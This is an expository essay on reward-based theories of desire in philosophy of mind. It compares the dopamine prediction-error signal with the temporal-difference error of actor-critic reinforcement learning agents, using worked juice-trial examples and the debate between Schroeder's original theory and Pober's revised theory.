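# Temporal-difference error in actor-critic agents as an analogue of the dopamine signal in reward theories of desire

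## Desire, dopamine and the actor-critic agent

Reward theories of desire, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, hold that wanting something is a matter of how a creature learns. On these views, when a person wants tea, their brain treats getting tea as a reward. It does so in a learning system whose signal is dopamine, a chemical that a small population of midbrain cells releases across much of the forebrain. Timothy Schroeder worked out the best-known version in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. Computer scientists also build programs that learn from reward. One common design, the actor-critic agent, computes a quantity called the temporal-difference error at each step of its learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as expected if they signaled this error.

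The temporal-difference error resembles the dopamine signal, so if desire in an animal consists in something the dopamine system does, the error, or the critic that produces it, might do the same thing in a machine. One doubt is that a programmer usually sets the machine's reward as a number, whereas no one does this for a monkey.

### What a theory of desire has to explain

Schroeder's *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she can't yet. The thought of tea pleases her and the lack of it bothers her. She keeps thinking about tea, and having some seems like a good idea to her. Philosophers agree that these things tend to go together, but disagree about which of them, if any, the desire consists in and which are only its usual effects.

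A theory also has to fit desires less conspicuous than Nora's. Ben may want new skates for two or three months before he buys a pair, and for most of that time the desire is inactive. Philosophers call such a desire *standing*, and call a desire *occurrent* while it is active in someone's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. They also distinguish intrinsic desires, for things people want for their own sake, from instrumental ones, for things people want as a means to something else. Someone can want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and perhaps also because he sleeps badly when the child is in trouble. People also seem to want things they could not bring about by any action, such as for a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do.

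The most widely held theory is the action-based theory, which says that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The theory can explain the case of Ben, who keeps his dispositions while he sleeps. The committee is harder to explain, and so is a tennis player described by Dennis Stampe. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way even though he doesn't want to double fault.

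On the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson has defended a view of this kind. He argues in part that we can conceive of creatures that feel but cannot act, and that such creatures would seem to want whatever would please them. Opponents reply that a satisfied desire seems to cause pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect.

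According to the reward-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "learning-based", to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that adjusts an organism's dispositions in light of outcomes. Acting and feeling are then effects of desire, which Schroeder supports with evidence that the dopamine system underlies both. A creature unable to move or feel could therefore still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Many people find this hard to accept, but it is also why a learning program can be considered a candidate for having desires.

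### How an actor-critic agent learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how agents can improve their behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which here means its situation as far as it can detect it. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward *r*, and enters a new state *s′*. The reward can be positive, negative or zero, and in many tasks it is zero nearly all the time, as in a board game where only the final result counts. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

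Reward is different from value. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, explains the difference with a cup of coffee. Perhaps only drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is no treat, yet it has high value, because it is a step on the way to the drinking. The value of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

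V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. E is the average over possible outcomes if the agent keeps acting as it does now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the value. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* compares γ to the chance of surviving each step. A distant reward then counts for less because the agent may not survive to collect it.

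Delayed reward makes learning difficult. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until it has made several other turns, any of which could have been the mistake. This is the temporal credit assignment problem. The actor-critic design addresses it by dividing the agent into two parts. The actor chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The critic learns a value function, which estimates the value, V, of each state. According to Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, the critic's purpose is to use predictions to give the actor useful feedback immediately, when the reward itself may be far off.

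That feedback is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is the critic's estimate before the step. The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted value of the new state, add up to a revised estimate made one step later. δ is positive when things have gone better than estimated and negative when they have gone worse. Haas borrows an illustration from Richard Sutton, who developed the method with Andrew Barto. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives 60%. The temporal-difference method lowers Monday's forecast as soon as Tuesday's differs from it, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

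The critic corrects its estimate for the state the agent has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that the critic corrects at each update. The critic uses one uncertain estimate to correct another, which Barto admits looks like the blind leading the blind, but the later estimate tends to be a little more accurate because it includes one more piece of real data, the reward just received. Under fairly general conditions the estimates converge on the true values, and the error then averages zero.

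The same δ trains the actor. In a simple version the actor stores a preference h(s, a) for each action *a* in each state, and turns preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp h(s, a) / Σ_b exp h(s, b)

The sum runs over all the actions available in that state. After each step, the actor changes the preference for the action it has just taken:

h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. So δ scales the change in how probable that action will be next time. Take two actions with equal preferences, each with probability 0.5, and let β be 0.5. If the agent takes the first action and δ is 1, the probability of that action in that state rises to about 0.62. If δ is −1 it falls to about 0.38, and if δ is 0 it stays where it was, however large the reward.

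A standard actor does not use the critic when it chooses an action, since neither V nor δ appears in the formula for π. The critic affects behaviour only by training the actor, so if learning were switched off in a trained agent, deleting its critic would not change what the agent did. This does not hold for all reinforcement learning agents, because some choose whichever action has the highest estimated value.

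The design goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. The task was to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart ran into the end of its track, which could come long after the push that caused the failure. The system used two simple elements modelled loosely on neurons. One searched for a good rule for pushing, and the other, the critic, learned to turn the rare failure signal into a running evaluation of each push. Sutton developed the critic's learning rule as part of the work for a doctoral dissertation.

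Barto also prefers to treat an actor and its critic together as a model of one learning component inside an animal, and warns against treating the actor as the whole animal and the critic as an outside judge. An animal probably has many such components, only some of which control its movements. In Barto's version, the critic has a fixed part, set by evolution, which assigns a reward to what the animal senses, and an adaptive part, which learns the values.

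### The error over a series of juice trials

A small example shows how the error behaves. A light comes on at an unpredictable time, a moment follows when juice is due, and then the juice arrives, giving a reward of 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1), the learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at 0. The value of the waiting period before the light is held at 0, which is a simple way to represent a long, irregular wait that gives no warning of the light.

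On trial 1, the error stays at 0 until the juice arrives, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The critic then raises the value it assigns to that moment from 0 to 0.5.

On trial 2, the move from the light to the juice-due moment produces a positive error, because the second state now has a value of 0.5 and the first still has a value of 0: δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice then gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The critic's new estimates are 0.25 for the light and 0.75 for the juice-due moment, so on trial 3 the light produces an error of 0.25 as soon as it comes on.

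| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ on moving from light to juice-due moment | δ at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The errors in each row add up to the amount of juice the agent got on that trial, which is 1 for the four numbered trials and the trial after learning, and 0 for the trial without juice. Practice therefore moves the error to an earlier time without changing its total. The error ends up at the light because nothing predicts the light. If the juice then fails to come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the moment when it was due, and that one error cuts the value of that moment from 1 to 0.5.

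The reward is the same on every trial with juice, 0 at the light and 1 at the juice, but the error has moved. Barto works through a similar case in which a monkey has to reach for a morsel of food, pick it up and carry it to its mouth, with a reward of 1 only when it tastes the food. There too the errors move backwards from the food, and each one strengthens the movement just before it. This is how an actor learns the early steps of a sequence that is rewarded only at the end.

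Well before actor-critic agents existed, psychologists had found signs that animals learn from error. If a rat learns that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light together with a sound before the same food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called "blocking", in the 1960s. If reward alone drove learning, the rat should learn about the sound too, since the food still comes every time. Learning from error would explain the result, because the light already predicts the food, so the error at the food is zero. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1972. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), Sutton and Barto's method extended that model from whole trials to events in real time.

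### The same pattern in dopamine neurons

Wolfram Schultz had spent about a decade recording single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys, and the 1997 article combined those recordings with the theory. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared to receive a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst at the light and did not respond to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come, even though this was more than a second after the light and no other cue marked the moment. If the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded alike to apple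 and juice, but did not fire the burst after a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth. Neuroscientists call such brief rises and dips *phasic* dopamine activity, to distinguish them from dopamine's slow background level.

Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error, δ. A burst of firing signals a positive error, an unchanged rate signals zero error, and a drop below the resting rate signals a negative error. They also ran a simulation with cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. The error first appeared at the reward and, with learning, moved to the first cue. When they withheld the reward on one trial, a large negative error appeared at the time it was due. They suggested that the dopamine signal could train the animal's predictions, as δ trains a critic, and could also influence the choice of action, either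 by training a policy or directly. In the direct version, a creature continues its current action while δ is positive and otherwise picks a new one at random, so the error helps select actions as they happen, which it does not do in a standard actor. This work showed that the dopamine signal resembles δ, but it left open what dopamine causes. Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic result likely one of the most replicated in neuroscience, although later tests have also found exceptions serious enough that the model may have to be revised or abandoned.

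### Two meanings of "reward signal"

Philosophers and computer scientists use the phrase "reward signal" for different things. In Schroeder's writing it means the release of dopamine, which changes what the organism is disposed to do. In computer science it usually means *r*, the number the agent receives at each step. In the juice example, once learning is over, *r* is 0 at the light while δ, the quantity that dopamine appears to follow, is 1. At the juice, *r* is 1 and δ is 0. Someone who read Schroeder with the computer scientist's meaning in mind would therefore look for the counterpart of dopamine in the wrong part of the agent.

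Other authors' terms add to the confusion. Barto calls *r* "primary reinforcement" and calls δ "effective reinforcement" because the actor learns from it. Schultz and colleagues often use "reward" for the juice itself.

Below, *reward* as a quantity always means *r*. The *learning signal* is the signal that changes a system's dispositions after an outcome, which is dopamine release in Schroeder's theory and δ in an actor-critic agent. A *reward prediction error* is any gap between the reward received and the reward expected, and the temporal-difference error is one form of it. A *primary reward* is an outcome that an animal finds rewarding without having learned to, such as food when it is hungry. The central phrase in Schroeder's theory, "to treat something as a reward", describes what a brain does with an outcome such as getting tea, which it can do without anyone having assigned the tea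 a number.

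## The original reward theory: to desire is to treat something as a reward

Schroeder set out the theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) made it the basis of an account of good will and virtue. In both books, to have an intrinsic desire for P is to treat P as a reward, where P is a state of affairs such as drinking some tea. The theory covers only intrinsic desires because Arpaly and Schroeder think that instrumental desires follow from intrinsic ones together with beliefs.

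### What makes something a reward

In Schroeder's technical sense of the word, an outcome is a reward for a creature if representing it tends to produce a particular signal in the creature, one that drives reward-based learning. Such a reward need not be earned, though in everyday English a reward usually is. In *Can machines have desires?*, a 2019 student thesis from Brown University, Tan describes an experiment in which B. F. Skinner gave caged pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. One bird started walking in circles, and another started thrusting its head into a corner. The food strengthened whatever the pigeons happened to be doing just before it came, even though they had done nothing to earn it.

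The learning need not be a change in behaviour. Tan also cites a 2001 study in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the midbrain region that releases dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised so that it processed the tone's frequency better. When the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there, the change did not occur.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner (retold in Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). Juan steps back to match his partner's approach, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward for him and he wanted it, probably as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as approval.

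Schroeder identifies Juan's desire for approval with a lasting feature of how his brain is organised, namely that any representation of approval that occurs will contribute to the learning signal. The desire is not the signal itself, because the signal is over in a moment and Juan still wants approval when he is asleep. Pober compares such a state to a light bulb wired to a switch. The representation works the switch and the learning signal is the light. The bulb is still there when it is unlit, just as the desire is still there when there is no signal.

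In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (2017), edited by Lauria and Deonna, Schroeder describes what this organisation might look like in a human brain. Perceptions and thoughts activate areas of the cortex, which send signals to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. This region has fairly stable dispositions to pass on some of these signals and not others. The signals it passes on reach part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, which compares them with expected reward. The difference determines how much dopamine is released. Schroeder calls these expectations "gut-level" because they can differ from what a person consciously believes will happen. On this account, an intrinsic desire is a perceptual or conceptual representation with the right kind of connection to the reward system.

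### Why not action or pleasure?

Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, a category whose nature science has to discover. People could identify water by its look and taste long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry then explained those properties. Similarly, people identify desires by their effects on action, feeling and thought, and Schroeder looks for the common cause of these effects. He finds it in the dopamine system, whose central job he takes to be producing a learning signal.

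Reviewers have questioned two steps in this reasoning. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder conflates the everyday and technical senses of "reward". Rewarding people in the everyday sense plausibly means giving them something they want, but it doesn't follow that a theory of reinforcement, a process that needs no awareness or effort, will reveal what wanting is. The journal's reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* accepts that all desires may need the dopamine system to produce action, but points out that they need not all be located there. Some might begin as judgements about what would be best and use the dopamine system only to take effect.

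The natural-kind argument therefore needs support from cases in which desire and its usual effects do not occur together. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He seems not to want the radios on, but a simple action-based theory implies that he does. The reward theory avoids this result because a disposition to turn on radios does not by itself make the sound of a radio affect a learning signal. Habits raise a similar problem. Tan describes someone who habitually leaves the refrigerator door open when hungry and is annoyed hours later to find the milk spoiled.

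Pober mentions a harder version of Quinn's case, in which turning on a radio produces the right learning signal but the man is otherwise unchanged. The reward theory seems to imply that this man wants the radios on. Anyone who thought the original man lacked a desire because he felt nothing and saw no point in what he did will probably think the same of this one. This matters for machines because a simple actor-critic agent closely resembles the modified man. It has dispositions to act and a signal that trains them, and it can work without pleasure or reasons.

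The other main case against the action-based theory is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, creatures that feel but cannot act. Sunshine delights them and they dread thunderstorms, so they seem to want sunny weather, yet they have no disposition to bring it about. Tan uses them to show that treating something as a reward does not require acting for it either. But Strawson invented them to support a pleasure-based theory, and they fit it better, because he describes their feelings but no learning. If sunshine had no effect on what they later noticed, thought or felt, Schroeder would have to deny that they wanted it.

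Tan uses a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues to separate desire from pleasure. Former heroin users in a hospital received an undisclosed dose of morphine each day from Monday. By Wednesday they had a good idea of what that week's dose was like. To keep receiving it on Thursday and Friday, they had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for saline. Tan also cites a 1991 study by Berridge and Valenstein, in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat, but the rats did not make the tongue and paw movements that usually accompany a taste they enjoy.

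These findings are good evidence that a creature can work for something without enjoying it when it comes, but weaker evidence for the reward theory in particular. The evidence that the morphine was a reward is that people pressed a lever for it, which an action-based theory can explain equally well. As Tan describes the study, no one measured a learning signal. The findings also don't rule out every pleasure-based theory. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, and someone might enjoy imagining a dose but still find the dose itself worthless.

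The reward theory has an advantage in explaining the strength of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a child to do well. This person may do more for the child when wide awake and in a good mood than when tired and low, but it would be odd to say that the desire grows and shrinks with their mood. If a desire's strength is the amount of learning that its apparent satisfaction would cause, that strength can stay the same while the desire's effects on action and feeling vary.

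### Finding the parts in an actor-critic agent

In an actor-critic agent, the learning signal is the temporal-difference error δ. By Schroeder's reasoning, δ cannot be the agent's desire, because each error lasts for a single step and δ may be zero for long stretches while the agent, if it wants anything, still wants it.

The desire would be whatever makes a represented outcome raise δ. In the juice example, suppose a fixed rule sets *r* to 1 when the agent detects juice and to 0 otherwise. Since *r* is a term in δ, detecting juice adds 1 to δ. The rule corresponds to the stable dispositions that Schroeder finds in the orbitofrontal cortex, and it remains in place between trials, when there is no juice to detect. This agent meets Schroeder's description of a standing desire for juice, provided that detecting juice counts as representing it.

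The size of *r* would be the strength of the desire. If apple juice gives a reward of 1 and orange juice gives 2, detecting orange juice adds twice as much to the error δ. Lowering the actor's learning rate β would make the agent slower to change its behaviour in response to either juice, but the two contributions to δ would stay the same. In the case of the child, too, the desire keeps its strength while its effect on action varies.

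The reward *r* is not the only thing that raises δ. After training, the light produces an error of 1 although it brings no reward. If the agent intrinsically desired every represented outcome that raises δ, it would want the light for its own sake. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* explains that Schroeder excludes this by counting a representation as an intrinsic desire only if it could go on producing reward signals without its association with representations of other things.

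The light fails this test. Suppose the juice stops coming after training, with the learning rate α still at 0.5. On the first two trials without juice, the light still produces an error of 1. That error falls to 0.75 on the third trial, 0.5 on the fourth, and about 0.02 by the tenth. If the juice then returns, it adds 1 to the error at once, as it did before. So the fixed rule that gives juice its reward is a better candidate for the intrinsic desire than the values the critic has learned. In Barto's design that rule is part of the critic, but in many programs it belongs to the task software, and whether a reward supplied from outside can count is a separate question.

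Food is rewarding to an animal only when the animal needs it, so by the same test Schroeder concludes that the animal intrinsically desires a steady internal state, such as a certain level of blood sugar, and desires food only as a means to it. The reviewer finds it a stretch to say this of a hungry child reaching for a roll. A designer could reproduce the problem in an artificial agent by letting juice give a reward of 1 only when an internal fluid gauge reads low. Schroeder would then have to say that the agent intrinsically desires a certain reading on the gauge.

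Dislikes also lack a neat counterpart in a standard actor-critic agent, which has one error that can be positive or negative. Schroeder thinks that the brain almost certainly has a separate punishment system, although researchers have not clearly identified its output, and Arpaly and Schroeder use this system to explain aversions. Suppose one pole-balancing agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, and another receives nothing until the pole falls and then −1. With discounting, both agents do best by keeping the pole up as long as possible, and the two schemes rank every policy in the same order. But the first agent would seem to desire that the pole stay up, and the second only to be averse to its falling.

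### Rewards that arrive exactly as expected

Once learning is over, expected juice produces no error in the agent and no burst in the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The monkeys keep working for the juice, though, so they clearly still want it. Wanting juice therefore can't mean that juice produces a learning signal. Similarly, after years of dancing, Juan might fully expect his partner's smile, so that it no longer set off any signal, but he would surely still want it.

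The reply is that the theory requires a representation to contribute to the signal, and something can contribute to a total of zero. If a person's wages exactly cover their rent, their bank balance is unchanged, but without the wages it would have fallen. Expected juice likewise contributes 1 to the error, which the critic's estimate cancels. When the juice fails to arrive, nothing offsets the estimate, so the error is negative.

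| Moment when juice is due | δ if the juice comes | δ if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| After learning | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The difference equals *r* on every row, as long as what follows is equally valuable with or without the juice, because learning changes what the agent expects but not what the juice contributes. Schroeder needs the difference to stay constant if the desire is to persist while its satisfaction becomes routine. Tan gives the example of people who always sleep in a comfortable bed. They barely notice it, but they would enjoy it greatly after ten nights without one, and it seems natural to say that they wanted it all along.

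But a negative error at a missing outcome does not show that the agent wants that outcome for its own sake. Suppose a tone always comes before the light, and the agent has learned the whole sequence. If the tone sounds but the light does not appear, and the value of the agent's situation returns to zero, the error is −1, just as it is when juice fails to appear. The reply therefore works only together with the test that separated the juice from the light.

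The original theory also doesn't explain how a desire moves anyone to act. The reward term *r* contributes when the juice arrives, after the monkey has touched the lever. Pober rejects the theory largely because of this timing.

### Tan's argument that actor-critic agents have desires

Tan applies the reward theory directly to actor-critic agents and concludes that they can plausibly have desires. In Tan's example, the pole-balancing task, the critic estimates the expected reward for pushing the cart in each of two directions. The actor uses these estimates to choose an action, and the program then compares the reward received, r, with the estimate for that action, V. Tan writes the error as δ = r − V. A positive error raises the estimate for the chosen action, which makes the agent more likely to choose it again in similar circumstances.

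Tan holds that *r* is a reward because of its place in this subtraction. Because *r* comes first, a reward above the estimate yields a positive error, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action that produced it. If a programmer swapped the two terms and changed nothing else, the agent would come to favour actions that yield less than the estimate. In the normal order, *r* contributes to a positive learning signal that steers the agent towards getting more of it. According to the theory, this is what it is to treat something as a reward, and so to desire it.

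Tan's description differs from a standard actor-critic agent in two ways. First, its error has no term for the value of the next state. With δ = r − V, the light in the juice example would never produce an error, because no reward arrives with it, and the critic could not pass the value of the juice back to earlier moments. In the 1983 version of the pole task, where the only feedback came at a failure, an agent with this error could learn only about the last push, even if a push several steps earlier had caused the failure.

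Second, Tan lets the critic's estimates drive the choice of action. Tan compares this to a diner who thinks less of a restaurant after disappointing sushi and goes elsewhere next time. Some reinforcement learning agents choose actions this way, but a standard actor does not use the critic's estimates when it selects an action.

Neither correction defeats the argument. In the full formula *r* still has a positive sign, so a larger reward means a larger error, and a positive error still makes the agent more likely to repeat the action. But the missing term adds the value of the next state to the error, so Tan's reasoning would apply equally to a learned cue such as the light. It needs Schroeder's further condition to pick out intrinsic desires.

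Tan's conclusion also depends on the reward theory being true, as Tan acknowledges. Someone who denies that the modified radio man wants anything can accept Tan's account of how the agent works and still deny that it has a desire. It is less clear what the agent would desire. The reward theory identifies a desire for P with treating P as a reward, where P is a state of affairs, such as the pole staying upright. But Tan shows the agent treating *r*, a number, as a reward. Whether that number represents anything about the pole depends on what gives the agent's internal quantities their content, and for that Tan relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory of representation.

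## The revised reward theory: to desire is to expect reward

Jeremy Pober, a philosopher at the University of Lisbon, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks they chose the wrong state. He describes the system as constantly computing how much reward the creature is getting now and how much it can expect a moment later. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states concerning received reward, while Pober, in a paper *Erkenntnis* accepted in November 2024, identifies them with states concerning expected reward. On his theory, people desire what they expect to find rewarding, which may differ from what they turn out to find rewarding.

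### Marge's frog legs and Homer's Milky Way

Marge has never tasted frog legs. She believes she will hate them, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. From then on she orders them when she can. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

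The taste plausibly produces a positive learning signal in Marge and a negative one in Homer. So the original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the Milky Way bar. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge formed a new desire at the party and that Homer very much wanted the bar until he tasted it.

Pober does not think these cases refute the original theory, because Arpaly and Schroeder can redescribe them. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Schroeder already allows that people can have desires they are unaware of. But any pleasant surprise could be redescribed in this way. Someone who first hears opera at sixty and loves it would count as having wanted something like it for decades.

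On the revised theory, Homer's desire for a Milky Way is his reward system's standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to things that predict one, such as the wrapper. A monkey likewise wants juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice, such as a light. The monkey desires the juice and not the light, because the light is only a sign. Pober adds that the brain must contain a real link between the sign and the thing it predicts. Such links are common, and even the yellow skin of a banana comes to predict its taste. The theory therefore leaves out only rewards that a creature has no idea it will like, such as the frog legs in Marge's case.

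The expectation here is what Schroeder calls gut-level. Marge's low opinion of frog legs was a belief, whereas Homer's expectation showed in his watering mouth. On Pober's theory, someone who knows that a café's cake is dry still wants it if their reward system expects it to be delicious.

### The argument from timing

Pober's main argument, which doesn't depend on intuitions about Marge and Homer, is that desires cause people to act before they have what they want. Pober quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." The monkey reaches for the lever before any juice arrives. At that moment its reward system has registered no reward from the juice, but its expectation of reward has risen because the light has come on. If either the registered reward or the expected reward causes the reaching, it must be the expected reward.

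Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that they are describing standing desires, which exist before, during and after the action. Pober answers that an occurrent desire is a standing desire switched on, like a light bulb. A desire that can switch on only after the juice arrives cannot be what moves the monkey to get it. So the standing desire must belong to the part of the system that can become active before the monkey acts.

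This reply assumes that whatever moves the monkey is the standing desire in its active form. The original theory could instead treat the desire as a more remote cause. In the juice example, the critic values the light at 1 only because a fixed rule gives juice a reward of 1. On this view, the rule is the desire, and it produces the expectation that moves the monkey. Pober objects that this puts desire one step away from the state that motivates, when the reason for looking at the reward system was to find what causes the things desires cause.

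### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered identifying desires with expected reward and rejected the idea. An expectation is a prediction, which can be true or false, but a desire is neither. If Homer predicts that the bar will be delicious, he is mistaken, but it would be odd to call his wanting it false. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas if a desire and the world don't match, the world falls short. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Lauria and Deonna list the idea that the world should conform to our desires among the dogmas of recent work on desire.

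Received reward does not raise the same difficulty. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, the activity on that side of the system cannot misrepresent how much reward a creature is getting, because getting the reward consists in that activity.

Drawing on the philosopher Bence Nanay, Pober replies by distinguishing what a state represents from how a creature uses it. Suppose someone both believes and wants it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states represent a sunny day in Boston, and that representation will turn out accurate or inaccurate. If the morning is grey, the person should give up the belief, whereas the desire would be a reason to switch on a machine that controlled the weather, if they owned one. A desire could therefore have the content of a prediction, as long as the creature does not treat it as it treats its predictive beliefs. Peter Carruthers goes further in *Pleasure and Desire*,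 arguing that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the creature, and can get this right or wrong.

The Boston example doesn't fully account for Homer's case, though, because its belief and desire are both about sunshine. Homer's prediction is that a Milky Way will be rewarding, while his desire is for a Milky Way. When he bites into the bar, he has what he wanted, but the prediction is false. So what would satisfy the desire differs from what would make the prediction true, even though Pober identifies the desire with the state that predicts the reward.

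Pober's own test of use also raises the question of whether the estimates of an artificial agent's critic are desires. The critic revises them much as people revise beliefs about the future. When juice fails to arrive, the critic lowers its estimate to bring it closer to the facts. By Pober's test, the estimate would count as a desire only if it also led the agent to change the facts.

### Expected reward in an actor-critic agent

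In an actor-critic agent, the reward *r* corresponds to received reward and the critic's estimate *V* to expected reward. The two theories then disagree about when the agent starts to want juice. On the original theory, it wants juice before its first trial, because the rule that rewards juice is already in place. On the revised theory, the untrained agent is like Marge. Nothing yet predicts juice, so the agent doesn't want it. The desire develops over the following trials, as the light comes to produce an error.

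However, *V* combines how rewarding the juice would be with how likely it is to come, so it is not quite the expectation that Pober needs. If juice follows the light on only one trial in ten, the value of the light settles at around 0.1, but a thirsty animal might want the juice just as much as before. Pober points to evidence that the brain represents reward and uncertainty separately, whereas a standard critic stores a single number.

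A more serious problem is that a standard actor does not use the estimate *V* when it chooses an action, even though *V* is available before the agent acts, as the argument requires. Suppose that when the light comes on, the agent can press a lever for juice or wait, and that its preferences for these actions are 2 and 0. It presses with a probability of about 0.88. Changing the critic's value for the light from 1 to 5, or to 0, does not immediately change that probability.

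The change would make the agent less likely to press on later trials. Suppose the programmer has set the value to 5. The agent presses, gets juice worth 1, and the trial ends, so the error is 1 − 5 = −4. With the actor's learning rate β at 0.5, the preference for pressing falls from 2 to 0, and the next time the light comes on, the agent presses with a probability of only 0.5. This happens because the error subtracts the value of the state the agent has just left, so making the critic expect more reward lowers the error. If *V* were the agent's desire, strengthening it should have made the agent more likely to press.

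So the timing argument does not carry over to a standard actor-critic agent. Pober rules out received reward because it comes too late to cause the action, but this leaves expected reward as the cause only if there are no other candidates. The actor's stored preferences are another candidate, because they exist before the action and determine the action's probability.

### Is it enough for expectation to have trained the actor?

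The critic's estimates helped train the actor's preferences, so a defender of the revised theory might say that expectation causes the agent's actions indirectly, through what the actor has learned.

But if influence through past learning is enough, received reward has it too. Every error that trained the actor included *r* as well as the critic's estimates, and without *r* the critic would have had nothing to predict. Pober preferred expected reward because received reward arrives too late to cause the action, but that reason fails if past rewards can count as causes, since the juice from earlier trials comes before today's lever press. If the influence must instead be present at the moment of action, *V* does not have it.

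Ordinary cases also give a reason to require a present influence. Suppose Homer's childhood love of Milky Ways had trained his hand to pick one up at every checkout, but he now expected nothing from them and felt no pull towards them. Most people would call this a habit and would not conclude that he wanted the bar. The original Homer seemed to want it because his expectation was active as he unwrapped it.

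### Agents that choose by comparing values

Other reinforcement learning agents do use expected reward when they act. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates are 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting, it will normally press. If a programmer raises the estimate for waiting to 5, it will normally wait, without any further learning. Pober's argument applies here because the expectation is present when the agent acts and affects what it does.

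Animals seem to choose in more than one way. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes a rat that presses a lever for cheese. A rat that is planning expects the lever to bring cheese and judges the cheese to be good. A rat relying on what Redish calls its procedural system has stored only that pressing the lever is good, and the cheese plays no part in the choice. Researchers can tell these rats apart by pairing cheese with a drug that causes nausea. Only the planning rat then stops pressing. Many experiments have found that rats respond to such a change after limited training but not after extended training.

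The experiment does not show whether the procedural rat resembles a standard actor or a Q-learning agent. Both would keep pressing, because making the cheese unpleasant does not change a stored preference or value until the agent presses again and experiences the result. The revised theory allows outdated expectations, since Homer's was decades old. But Pober also requires a link between the sign and the particular thing it predicts, and that link is clearest in the planning rat, which expects cheese. Among artificial agents, the strongest case for applying the theory would be one that predicts particular outcomes and compares them before acting.

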